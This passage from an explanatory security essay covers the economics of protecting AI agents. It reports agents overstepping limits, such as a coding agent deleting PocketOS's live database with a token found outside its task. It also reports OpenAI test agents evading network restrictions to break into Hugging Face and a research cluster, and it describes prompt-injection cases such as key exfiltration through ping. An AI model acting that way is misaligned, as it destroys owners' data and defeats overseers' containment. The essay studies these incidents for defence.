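An owner can also be legally responsible for what an agent tells people. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's website chatbot told him that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of getting their ticket. The chatbot linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt flew at full price, and Air Canada refused him a partial refund.

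The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care, its statement was misleading, and it had not taken reasonable care to make the statement accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada denied liability for what the chatbot said. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

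*Moffatt* is a small-claims ruling with limited weight, and Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. In a message to a mailing list for lawyers, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis superficial, but expected many similar cases. The tribunal also did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. Under the common-law doctrine of apparent authority, a firm can be bound by a deal its representative had no permission to make if the firm led the other side to reasonably believe that permission existed. *Moffatt* does not settle how this doctrine applies to AI agents.

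The Regional Court of Munich went further on 9 June 2026, when it held Google liable for AI-written search summaries that had wrongly linked two publishers to scams. Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*, reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. The court rejected the defence that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, argued in September 2026 that existing consumer protection law covers what companies' agents do. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson compared an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it. This is his opinion, not a ruling. US hacking laws may be harder to apply because they generally require a person to have intended the access.

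Neither the Canadian nor the German case involved an attacker. If a fraudster got the wholesale firm's assistant to promise a customer a refund, a tribunal following *Moffatt* would ask whether the firm had taken reasonable care. Limits on what the assistant could say might then help the firm's defence as well as reduce the damage, but neither case tested that.

### A smaller name for the agent

The firm could give its assistant a separate name and email address, and tell customers and suppliers that the assistant answers questions about invoices but never changes bank details. An attacker who hijacked it could still send an email announcing a new bank account, but recipients would have a reason to disbelieve it. This makes the assistant's identity less valuable to a thief, if recipients remember the rule and the assistant cannot write from the firm's main address.

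A new name also starts without a reputation. If the firm vouches for the assistant in everything, people will trust the new name as much as the old one, and a thief will gain as much by using it. Without any backing from the firm, the assistant will have to accept the worse treatment newcomers get until it earns people's trust.

A deposit is a possible compromise. Friedman and Resnick mention a bond that a central authority could take from anyone who misbehaves. If the firm put $500 behind its assistant's name, a supplier could reasonably trust the name with an order of up to $500, whatever its history. The supplier would have little reason to trust it with more, so the deposit would also limit what a thief could obtain. But someone would have to judge disputes, and small firms might not be able to afford a deposit large enough to be useful.

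A separate name does not make the assistant a separate legal person. The firm would probably still be liable for what the assistant says, as Air Canada was.

A signed statement of what the agent may commit to would limit its authority more precisely. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) argues that agents need permission rules before they act. The firm could sign such rules and attach them to the agent's messages. The rules might allow the agent to confirm orders of up to $500 but not to offer refunds. A customer's software could then reject anything outside the rules, much as a seller checks an AP2 mandate before accepting a purchase.

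This also lowers value, unlike a signature that only shows where a message came from. The malicious npm packages had valid signatures of that kind. But the limits work only if the recipient sees them. Air Canada's correct policy was one click away, and the tribunal did not expect Moffatt to look for it, so a notice elsewhere on the firm's website might give the firm little protection.

Clear limits on what an agent can commit to could also prevent embarrassment. In June 2026 a car dealer withdrew its chatbot's offer to buy back a car (Hughes, 2026, *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*). If the chatbot had been unable to make offers, or had marked them as needing approval, the dealer would have had nothing to withdraw. However, these limits do not stop a hijacked agent from lying. It could still send a phishing link, for example, without any authority to commit the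 firm.

### Delays, rate limits and second signatures

Delaying messages sent under a stolen name makes the name less valuable to a thief, but only if someone checks the messages before they reach customers. For example, a firm could hold its AI assistant's emails for 30 minutes so that an employee has time to cancel a fraudulent one.

For software, users can impose the delay themselves. The malicious release in September was the latest version for less than 36 minutes, and Cline's was available for about eight hours. Anyone who waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided both. Waiting helps only if someone finds the problem in the meantime, and it also delays urgent security fixes. GitHub scans every new npm version for malware and has a person confirm each detection before acting. Without that check, even a 1% false alarm rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases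 a day, since more than 30,000 packages are published daily.

Publishers can also hold a release until a person approves it. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) introduced a queue where each new version waits until a maintainer passes a second login check and releases it. Although this delays releases, it mainly guards access. An attacker must now get that approval too, but a release that gets through is worth as much to them as before.

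An npm setting might still have stopped the September attack. Publishers can use it to accept only queued releases from their build service. With it on, the intruder could not have published unattended by rewriting the release process. The setting had been available since May, more than two months before the August worm, but publishers had to turn it on.

Requiring several signatures is also a way of guarding access. It makes a compromise less likely if the signers are independent, but two agents that read the same malicious email may both approve the same fraud.

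Rate limits lower the value of a stolen identity only for harm that takes many actions. If the firm's assistant can send 40 emails a day, an attacker would need 25 days to reach 1,000 customers, so the limit would protect the email domain's reputation well. It would not stop a single message to the firm's largest customer. A limit on software releases would be nearly useless, because one malicious version can reach thousands of users.

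### Announcing that a name has been stolen

Fast public revocation lowers the value of a stolen name by shortening the time in which others trust it. Unlike expiry, it depends on somebody noticing the theft and on everyone who relies on the name hearing about it. Eleven days after the September attack on npm, neither the developer nor the main public databases of software flaws had issued a warning. Anyone who had saved the malicious version as the one to install might have kept using it.

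Users can sometimes spot a suspicious release without waiting for an announcement. If a publisher normally uses trusted publishing and a new version arrives without it, GitHub treats this as a useful sign that an attacker may have published with a stolen token. The researcher quoted by The Hacker News gave users similar advice after the Cline attack. This doesn't help when the attacker uses the publisher's own build service, as in August and September.

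After revoking a name, the owner also has to restore its reputation. In Friedman and Resnick's model, players have to punish even accidental cheating, because otherwise people would cheat deliberately and call it a mistake. Likewise, if customers forgave every firm that blamed a false promise on a hijacked agent, dishonest firms would make the same excuse.

Records made at the time could help an honest firm prove its case. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. If the agent cannot alter these logs, the firm could use them to show that the false promise came from an attacker's email and not from its own instructions.

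## What if the attacker does not want to sell what the agent holds?

Nobody would pay much for the wholesale firm's list of unpaid invoices, but the firm can't collect its money without it. An attacker could lock the list and demand a ransom, or delete it out of spite. Another might read the firm's mail for months, use the assistant to reach other computers, or run software at the firm's expense. The earlier break-even calculation included only what a thief could turn into cash, so it is not a reliable way to predict what these attackers will do.

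### Selling the files back to their owner

An extortionist's price depends on how badly the owner needs the files. In January 2025 the security company Halcyon described a campaign against files that companies stored with AWS. The attackers had AWS access keys that let them read and write the files. AWS lets a customer supply an encryption key with a request and does not keep that key afterward. The attackers used this feature to replace the files with encrypted versions, scheduled the files for deletion within seven days, and demanded bitcoin for the encryption key.

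No AI agent was involved, but many coding agents hold AWS keys of this kind. Narrowing a key's scope may not help much if the agent's task is to update the files, because an agent that can read and overwrite a file can also encrypt it.

Backups help more. Suppose the wholesale firm would lose $80,000 if it had to rebuild its billing records from paper and suppliers' copies. It would be better off paying any ransom below $80,000, if it trusted the attacker to return the records. If it can restore last night's copy for $3,000 in lost work, it should pay at most $3,000. Reducing the owner's loss therefore reduces the attacker's gain, which is not true of most thefts. An attacker who can't see the backups may still attempt the extortion.

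The backups have to be out of the agent's reach. If the agent's credential can delete them or shorten how long the storage service keeps them, an attacker who takes over the agent can remove them before demanding a ransom.

Backups don't protect against a threat to publish stolen data. In October 2025, a group called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters named 39 Salesforce customers on a website and threatened to release their records, but Salesforce refused to pay. The group also claimed responsibility for the August thefts that used tokens from Drift, the AI chat agent, though much of the data on the site came from a separate campaign in which callers tricked employees.

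Paying for silence is a worse bargain than paying for a decryption key. The firm can test the key on a file, but it can't check whether an extortionist has deleted every copy of the stolen data. Data minimization is the better defence here, because the attacker can threaten to publish only what the agent could read. Even then, a small mailbox may contain something so embarrassing that the firm would pay a lot to keep it private.

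### An instruction to delete everything

A low resale price does not discourage a saboteur, who wants the owner to lose something. In July 2025 an intruder added an instruction to delete users' files and cloud resources to Amazon Q's coding agent extension for a popular code editor. Amazon then included it in an official release. Amazon said that an error in the code stopped the instruction from running and that no customer's resources were affected. The intruder told the news site 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's poor security.

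Amazon traced the intrusion to a GitHub token with too broad a scope. A narrower token might have kept the instruction out of the release. Users could also have limited the damage by confining the agent to one project's folder and giving it a cloud credential that did not permit deletion. The agent could then have destroyed only that folder, and many programmers keep another copy of their code on GitHub.

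Sabotage that nobody notices is harder to contain. An attacker could get the wholesale firm's assistant to change a few prices each day instead of deleting the price list. If the firm keeps 14 nightly backups and discovers the changes after 20 days, every backup contains wrong prices. The firm also needs older copies, or a record of each change so that it can reverse the bad ones. It would be better still to let the assistant read prices but not edit them, since it doesn't need to change prices to answer questions about bills.

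### Losing a database with no attacker

The same limits matter when an agent makes a mistake. No attacker was involved when PocketOS's coding agent deleted its live database. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026 and reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.

The agent found that a credential didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It used a token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. The volume contained the live database, and Railway kept the recent backups in the same volume, so one request deleted both.

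PocketOS's software handles reservations and payments for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that some of these companies "literally cannot operate their businesses without us". Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported the loss of months of data. PocketOS eventually recovered the data, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*. The Verge warned that some details came from the chatbot's own explanation of what it had done, which may be unreliable, but the evidence for the deletion and the outage does not depend on that explanation.

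A thief would probably have seen little value in a token for managing web domains, and nobody gained anything from its use, but PocketOS and its customers still lost 30 hours of service. A narrower token would have helped, and a recent backup stored elsewhere would have shortened the outage. Railway could also have delayed the deletion by a day, which would have barely inconvenienced a legitimate user.

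Other owners have had similar losses. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly erased the finished edit of a television season in October 2026, a few weeks before its release. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells software for controlling what agents can reach, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. The count does not show how common such failures are, because nobody knows how many agents did similar work without trouble.

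### A hidden copy of every email

A spy may want only information, for as long as possible. In September 2025 Koi Security, a software security company, reported on postmark-mcp, a package that let AI agents send email through the Postmark email service. Earlier versions had worked as advertised, but a new version added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address linked to the package's developer. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package. The developer's purpose is unclear, but anyone reading that inbox would have seen whatever the agents sent, which could include invoices and password resets.

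Spending limits would not have helped, because the package made no payments. Expiring credentials would not have helped much either, because the owner would have kept giving the package a valid one so the agent could send email. Even a credential restricted to sending email would have permitted the copies.

An allowlist of recipients could have stopped the hidden copies, if the email service enforced it and applied it to hidden recipients too. The wholesale firm could let its assistant write only to addresses in its customer and supplier files. The hidden copies would then have failed from the first day, but the assistant could not answer a new customer until somebody added the address.

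Data minimization limits what a spy can learn, but deleting old data helps less against a spy than against a thief who breaks in once. If the firm's assistant deletes its notes after ten working days, a thief who copies its memory once gets 200 of them, but a spy who stays for another 50 working days gets 1,000 more. The firm therefore also has to end the spy's access, for example by regularly rebuilding the assistant from software it has checked, because a rebuild that includes the same malicious package would restore that access.

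A spy also doesn't need much data. If the firm is about to offer a hotel chain a year's supplies for $210,000, a competitor who learns that price can offer $209,000. The price couldn't be sold on a criminal market, and no sensible rate limit would stop someone from reading one email. The firm is safer keeping its offers out of the accounts mailbox, since the assistant doesn't need them to answer questions about bills.

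A government's spies may not need to make a profit. Raising the cost of each attack can still make them choose their targets more carefully, but lowering an agent's spending limit gives them no reason to stop.

### How Binance's thieves reached its wallets

An agent that holds almost nothing can still be useful to an attacker if it can reach something valuable. In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies this (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

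The attackers spent about five months preparing. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Binance's report on the attack. In June an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious search advertisement and installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. Binance detected the problem, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but it could not reset what the attackers had already learned about his job and who worked with him.

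In September someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer through a job site. At the end of the second interview, the engineer downloaded a coding assignment onto his work computer, as instructed. It installed malware that his security software did not detect.

On 20 October the attackers used his computer to get into an internal AI tool, and through it compromised the computers of two engineers on the wallet team. One was the engineer they had targeted in June. His new computer held a token for deploying containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers.

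On 29 October the attackers logged on to the other wallet engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials to deploy a container and ran a malicious script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes, five wallets sent them 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP. They also took other currencies, including bitcoin.

By Binance's account, the AI tool got the attackers only as far as two engineers' computers. They still needed the deployment token, and they did not use it against the wallets until nine days later. Constantin gives the tool a larger part, writing that the attackers used it to take control of the exchange's wallets. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs a security company, says that the use of the victim's own AI was new, but that none of the other steps, including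 the fake recruiter and the malicious file, required a model.

Binance's published account does not specify the tool's permissions. The tool must have offered some route from one employee's computer to two others. It may have run commands on them, or only passed along a file or message that the engineers trusted. It is also unclear whether the attackers manipulated a model or used the tool through an employee's login. Because of these gaps, the theft is weak evidence about how attackers take over agents, though it is good evidence that an internal AI tool can give them a way in.

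Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, said the exchange had loosened some employees' permissions while adopting AI in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push*. Binance will now restrict employees to the information their jobs require. EconoTimes does not report that the looser permissions contributed to the theft.

Limiting which computers the tool could affect might have stopped the attackers on 20 October. They had already spent so long on the attack that they might then have found another route, but they would have had to start again from an engineer who did not work on the wallets.

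Limits on the deployment token could have helped too. Segal lists an "over-broad deployment permission" among the ordinary failures in the attack. The attackers also used one engineer's credentials from another engineer's computer. A token bound to a private key on its owner's computer, as with DPoP, would have been useless on the other engineer's, although the attackers could have tried to use it from the owner's computer. A short expiry has the same weakness, because someone who controls an engineer's computer may be able to get a new token whenever the engineer does.

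A ceiling on withdrawals would have limited Binance's losses even after all this failed. If a separate service had limited the five wallets to a combined 10 million XRP an hour, the attackers could have taken at most 10 million in those four minutes, about 4% of what they got. An exchange would have to set the ceiling high enough for customers to withdraw their money, and keep it somewhere the deployment token could not change it.

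Constantin reports that companies and investigators had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets by 3 November, leaving about $3.45 billion. Owners can therefore recover some stolen cryptocurrency, but they can't count on it.

A spending cap can badly understate what the wholesale firm's assistant is worth to an attacker. Suppose the assistant can spend only $50, but an attacker who controls it has a 1% chance of using it to reach a payroll account holding $60,000. That chance is worth $600 on average, 12 times the cap. Moving the assistant to a computer with no connection to payroll would lower its value to the attacker far more than cutting the cap to $25.

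### Running up somebody else's bill

Some attackers want the agent's computing power or its access to AI models. In the eight-minute AWS intrusion that Brucato and Clark reconstructed, the intruder went on to use several AI models through the victim's account. The intruder also rented a machine with powerful AI chips at about $33 an hour, or nearly $24,000 a month.

Stolen bank passwords are cheap because they are hard to turn into cash, an obstacle that an attacker who wants to use a model does not face. The owner can also lose far more than the attacker gains. Sysdig, the security company that published the reconstruction, estimated in 2022 that one group's victims paid $53 in cloud bills for every dollar of cryptocurrency the group mined on their accounts.

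Spending limits suit this kind of theft well. If the wholesale firm's assistant normally uses $4 of model time a day, the firm can cap it at $10, and a thief can then use at most $6 a day without interrupting the assistant. The cap has to block further requests, because an alert may arrive hours after the money is spent. A limit on the number and type of machines the account can rent takes effect immediately, and the firm can set it at zero because its assistant never needs to rent one.

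A cap works less well against someone who wants the account for what it can produce. In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer keys to produce harmful images with its AI service, and of selling that access to others. Even $6 a day can pay for a lot of images or fraudulent emails. These would come from the firm's account, so the provider might suspend it or ask the firm to explain.

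### What an owner should ask

For each thing an agent holds, an owner should ask what an attacker could sell, and also what the attacker could destroy, reach or learn. The table lists the answers for the wholesale firm's assistant, assuming the firm has capped the assistant's spending but not yet restricted its access to the mailbox or customer file.

| The assistant's access | What could be sold? | What could be destroyed? | What could be reached? | What could be learned? |
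|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts mailbox | A few passwords | Years of correspondence | Any service that emails login codes there | Disputes, prices and planned offers |
| Payments | Little, if only approved suppliers can be paid | The week's budget | Suppliers' accounts | Whom the firm pays, and how much |
| Customer file | A contact list | The record of who owes what | Customers, through fraudulent emails | Customers' balances and habits |
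| AI model account | A few dollars of use a day | The assistant's ability to work that day | Any other service that accepts the same key | Past requests, if the provider stores them |

The firm should restrict the mailbox first, even though it would sell for little on a criminal market. An attacker with access to it can read login codes, and one who can also delete messages can hide warnings from other services. The firm could have login codes sent to a different address, give the assistant only the messages about invoices, and keep a copy of the correspondence that the assistant cannot change.

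## Is it better to lower the value or to guard access?

In the earlier formula for expected loss, guards and limits of equal strength reduce the loss equally. In practice, a guard's success rate depends on how hard attackers try, and a limit reduces only the kinds of loss it covers.

### Guards that failed against persistent attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. The designers of most of these defences had reported almost no successful attacks. Attackers who adapted their methods to each defence got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. Once a designer has settled on a defence, attackers can keep changing their text until something works.

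Attackers also benefit from repetition. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that one strong attack on Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 was controlling a computer through its screen, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

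*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, concludes that owners should treat the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats a program that might be malicious. It recommends that separate software check each action against explicit rules. A second model acting as a guard is not enough, because attackers can write text that gets past both. David C's essay for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly advises designers to plan for the injection risk they cannot remove. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

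One of the 11 real attacks in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* shows how limits can fail too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data to unfamiliar addresses. The limit that failed was its list of commands that needed no approval, which mistakenly included ping, a command that checks whether another computer is reachable. An instruction hidden in a code file got the agent to read secret keys and put them into the address it was pinging. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker.

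### Models that ignore most injections

Models have become much better at resisting injections. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a test by the security firm Gray Swan, which used 1,804 attacks from public contests, chosen because they worked on many models. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, which ran without Anthropic's injection filters. Among other companies' models, the lowest rate was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

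These attacks did not adapt to the model, and Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security. The Decoder reported 2.0% for an earlier model, Opus 5, on a previous version of the test. In the September card, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the figure for Opus 5 was 4.8%. Anthropic also changed which of its other filters ran during the test, so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise.

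The card also reports tests with attacks that Gray Swan or Anthropic had developed against earlier Claude models.

| Fable 5.1's task | Successful attempts, no injection safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios breached, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
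| Using a web browser | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The attacker had ten attempts at each browser scenario and 200 at each of the others. In the coding tests, Gray Swan had trained its attacking software on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers these conditions much harsher than real ones, because real attackers usually don't know how the target has set up its agent, and each failed attempt may expose them. But an attacker can buy a popular coding agent and practise on it in private.

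A model's resistance to attacks in one setting is weak evidence of its resistance in another. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in an earlier test of 129 browser scenarios. Gray Swan's stronger coding attacker succeeded against the same model in 90.93% of attempts without injection filters and 18.21% with them.

Fable 5.1's weak coding result came from an older model, Opus 4.8, which takes over requests caught by Anthropic's separate filter for hacking. Without the injection filters, every successful attack by the stronger coding attacker was on Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This may make Fable 5.1 look safer than it is, since the requests that triggered the hacking filter could also have contained the more dangerous attacks. But it suggests that a safeguard against one danger can weaken the defence against another.

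Narrowing an agent's permissions does not have this drawback. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that if the rules keep the same meaning and the software enforces them correctly, removing a permission never allows an action that the rules previously prohibited. An owner can therefore add restrictions without retesting the old ones, although each new restriction may block useful work.

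### Twelve attempts to empty a wallet

In a small experiment, guards stopped most attacks and a limit stopped the rest. In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude Haiku model operate a simulated cryptocurrency wallet. Six of the ten tasks contained a planted instruction, so 12 runs included an attack.

In eight of these runs, the model ignored the instruction or declined the task. In two more, Haiku reported trying to follow the instruction, but a safety filter in the software running the agent blocked it. In the last two, both models proposed sending money to a fake bridge, which was presented as a service for moving tokens between blockchains. The outside check on transactions blocked both transactions.

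The models also knew that they were working in a research simulation, which may have made them more careful. Still, the two proposals that got through show what is hard to guard against. The fake bridge looked just like a real one in the documentation the models read. When Ghosh separately had Opus 5.5 review similar transactions, it approved every one that involved a fake bridge.

The outside check simulated each transaction and refused any that cost the wallet too much without paying an approved recipient, so it did not need to recognise the fraud. The same rule would have blocked a genuine bridge unless the owner had made an exception for it, and the owner would then have to judge which bridges are genuine.

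In a larger test with scripted transactions instead of a working agent, Ghosh's check prevented 131 of 140 thefts. The other nine were slow drains, in which each trade lost too little for the check to refuse it. A budget of $5,000 per session kept each of these losses below $4,800, down from as much as $10,800 without it. Ghosh designed both the check and the attacks, so the success rate may not hold for other attacks.

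### The cost of a thousand attempts

Whether a better guard or a spending cap works better can depend on whether the owner counts compromises or money lost. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on an owner's agents, 1% succeed, and each compromise costs $5,000. The owner has ten compromises and loses $50,000. A better guard that cuts the success rate to 0.1% leaves one compromise and a loss of $5,000. A spending cap of $200 leaves all ten compromises but cuts the loss to $2,000.

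Now suppose each compromise also does $10,000 of harm to the owner's reputation, perhaps because the hijacked agent emails customers.

| | Compromises | Direct loss | Loss including reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither defence | 10 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Better guard | 1 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| $200 cap | 10 | $2,000 | $102,000 |
| Both | 1 | $200 | $10,200 |

The cap was the cheaper defence before, but it now leaves almost seven times as much loss as the guard. A payment cap doesn't reduce the harm from a fraudulent email, whereas a guard that stops an attack prevents all of its effects. With these numbers, the guard is better once each compromise does more than about $333 of reputational harm, which is a low threshold.

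Relying on guards alone carries a danger that the averages don't show. Anthropic's card notes that one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. If the 1,000 attempts are copies of one email sent to agents that share a model, a 0.1% success rate might mean that one campaign in a thousand compromises all of them. The average direct loss is still $5,000 per campaign, but the successful campaign would cost $5 million without the cap and $200,000 with it.

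A cap also protects an owner who has overestimated the guard. If someone finds an attack that succeeds 10% of the time despite the guard, 1,000 attempts produce 100 compromises. The direct loss is $500,000 without the cap and $20,000 with it, while the reputational harm is $1 million either way.

An owner should therefore limit money first, since a payment service can enforce an exact ceiling however the agent behaves. Guards matter more for the owner's name and for any private data the agent needs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also favours using both. It accepts that robust models reduce how much the outside checks have to stop, and objects only to relying on a model as the sole barrier.

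### When the broker becomes the prize

One possible objection to limiting what agents hold is that it often moves value instead of removing it. If a broker holds the real keys, an agent has nothing worth stealing, but an attacker who compromises the broker can use all of the keys. A service that issues short-lived tokens is just as attractive a target, because whoever controls it can issue more.

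A broker that serves many companies would concentrate value as Drift did. Thieves who stole Drift's tokens may have reached the data of more than 700 of its customers, though those customers had not given Drift their keys as a security measure.

A business might have 400 agents, each holding a key that can spend $5,000. If thieves have a 1% chance of stealing each key in a year, the business should expect four thefts and a loss of $20,000 that year. If it moves all 400 keys to a broker, one break-in could cost $2 million, and a 1% yearly chance of that also averages $20,000 a year. The broker reduces the average loss if it is any harder to rob than a single agent. If the yearly chance of a break-in at the broker is 0.1%, the average loss is $2,000 a year.

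But the chance of a break-in rises with the size of the prize. Nobody would spend $100,000 to steal one agent's $5,000. A thief who could cash out 30% of $2 million would gain $600,000, so spending $100,000 to break into the broker would pay if the chance of success were better than one in six. The business has replaced frequent small thefts with a rare one that might bankrupt it.

The best reply to the objection is that a broker is easier to defend than 400 agents. An agent has to read strangers' emails and decide what they mean, while a broker can accept a few fixed kinds of request and refuse everything else. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends keeping the trusted part of a system small and building it for one purpose, which leaves fewer places for flaws. The trusted part's designers must also assume that the agent may attack it.

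An incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows what can happen when a shared service is too capable. OpenAI was running agents in separate, restricted environments for training and testing, with some of the models' own safeguards turned off. The agents could reach a shared service that supplied software packages, could make internet requests on their behalf, and let them leave data for one another. Without direction from an outside attacker, the agents used the service to get around the network restrictions, broke into Hugging Face's systems and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

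A credential broker that can send any request to any address would have the same weakness as the package service. Critics of containment take such incidents as evidence that capable models will escape any confinement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the restrictions were incomplete, because they covered the agents' direct connections but not the service's. That is a fair account of this incident, but experts at a leading AI company still overlooked an indirect route that their own agents found.

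A business can limit the broker too. If the bank refuses to pay out more than $20,000 a day on the broker's credential, a thief who controls the broker for one day gets at most $20,000 instead of $2 million. The business can also divide its agents among several brokers, though each one needs maintenance.

The owner should also plan for a break-in. OpenAI's enterprise guide warns that shutting off a broker stops it from issuing new credentials, but tokens it has already issued keep working until they expire or somebody revokes them. Stopping an agent's task may not cancel its token either, and work already under way may continue after the token is cancelled.

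Even when authority is divided and capped, whoever holds the money and the power to issue credentials still needs strong protection. A small firm is usually better off leaving this to a bank, which already has staff guarding large sums.

### Refusals, approvals and engineering

Limits hinder the owner even when nobody attacks. In Ghosh's scripted test, a simple allowlist blocked 20 of 120 harmless transactions and missed 40 of the 140 thefts. In those 40, attackers used services on the list and changed the conditions after the check. For instance, a token's owner could raise its transfer fee just before a payment went through.

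Ghosh's own check blocked only three of the 120 harmless transactions. But over longer sessions of ordinary trading, the $5,000 budget blocked nine of 200 harmless transactions because it counted normal trading costs as losses. An owner could avoid this by raising the budget, but a thief could then take more. Permissions chosen by software can be more disruptive. In the trial of those permissions, 23% of tasks lacked one they needed.

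Asking a person to approve exceptions prevents some of these failures but takes time. If the wholesale firm's assistant asks for approval 20 times a day, someone has to decide 5,000 requests in 250 working days, which takes almost 42 hours at 30 seconds each. If two of the 5,000 are fraudulent, the person approves about 2,500 honest requests for each fraud and may well stop reading the requests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that people may also allow a harmful action because they misunderstand the prompt.

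The firm could require approval only for new recipients and unusually large payments. If that cuts requests to 100 a year, someone can spend ten minutes on each and phone the supplier, which takes less than 17 hours in total. This works only if the automatic limits on the other payments are tight enough that the firm can afford a mistake there.

Enforcing limits takes little computing. Ghosh's check consisted of about 300 lines of code and typically took 0.16 seconds per decision. Getting the check right was harder than running it. An independent audit found that the first version counted the amount the agent meant to pay as the amount the recipient received. An attacker who controlled a token could therefore divert much of a payment as a fee without the check recording a loss. Ghosh fixed this by checking what the recipient actually received.

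Guards also cost money, but the owner of an agent often pays for them indirectly. The model's developer trains it to resist injections and spreads the expense over many customers, so a small firm can get much better protection by switching models, whereas it would have to write its own list of approved suppliers. Filters can also reduce the quality of the work. In Gray Swan's test, the hacking filter sent about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs to the older model, though ordinary coding tasks would presumably trigger it less often.

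### How much to spend on guards

Once a limit has reduced the possible loss, an owner has less reason to pay for guards. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb (2002) worked out how much less in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. In a simplified form of their model, the owner chooses the amount *z* to spend on guards that minimises

total cost = *z* + *S*(*z*) × *L*

where *S*(*z*) is the chance of a breach after spending *z*, and *L* is the loss from a breach. Each additional dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before. The owner should stop when another dollar would reduce the expected loss by only a dollar.

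The example with 1,000 attempts fits this model if *S*(*z*) is the expected number of compromises. Suppose spending *z* dollars on guards reduces that number from ten to 10 / (1 + *z*/1,000), so spending $1,000 halves it to five. The table shows the cheapest choice for three levels of loss.

| Loss per compromise | Best spending on guards | Compromises that remain | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
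| $5,000, no cap | $6,070 | 1.4 | $7,070 |
| $200, with the cap | $410 | 7.1 | $1,410 |
| $10,200, with the cap and reputational harm | $9,100 | 1.0 | $10,100 |

If only direct losses count, the cap reduces the optimal spending on guards by more than 90%. With a cap of $100 or less, the owner should spend nothing on them. But if each compromise also does $10,000 of reputational harm, an owner with the cap should spend more on guards than an owner without it who faces only direct losses. The saving therefore depends on whether the cap applies to most of the harm.

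Gordon and Loeb found that, for the two families of curves they studied, an owner should never spend more than about 37% of the expected loss on guards. That limit is about $18,400 when the expected loss is $50,000, and about $740 when a cap reduces the expected loss to $2,000. However, Jan Willemson (2006) constructed a curve that met Gordon and Loeb's conditions but justified spending up to 50%.

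For one of their two families, it can also be best to spend nothing on protecting information that is extremely easy to attack, because adequate protection would cost too much. Their model does not include the option of limiting the loss. An agent that reads strangers' messages all day and falls to most strong attacks may also be too expensive to protect, and its owner would probably do better to take away its access to anything valuable.

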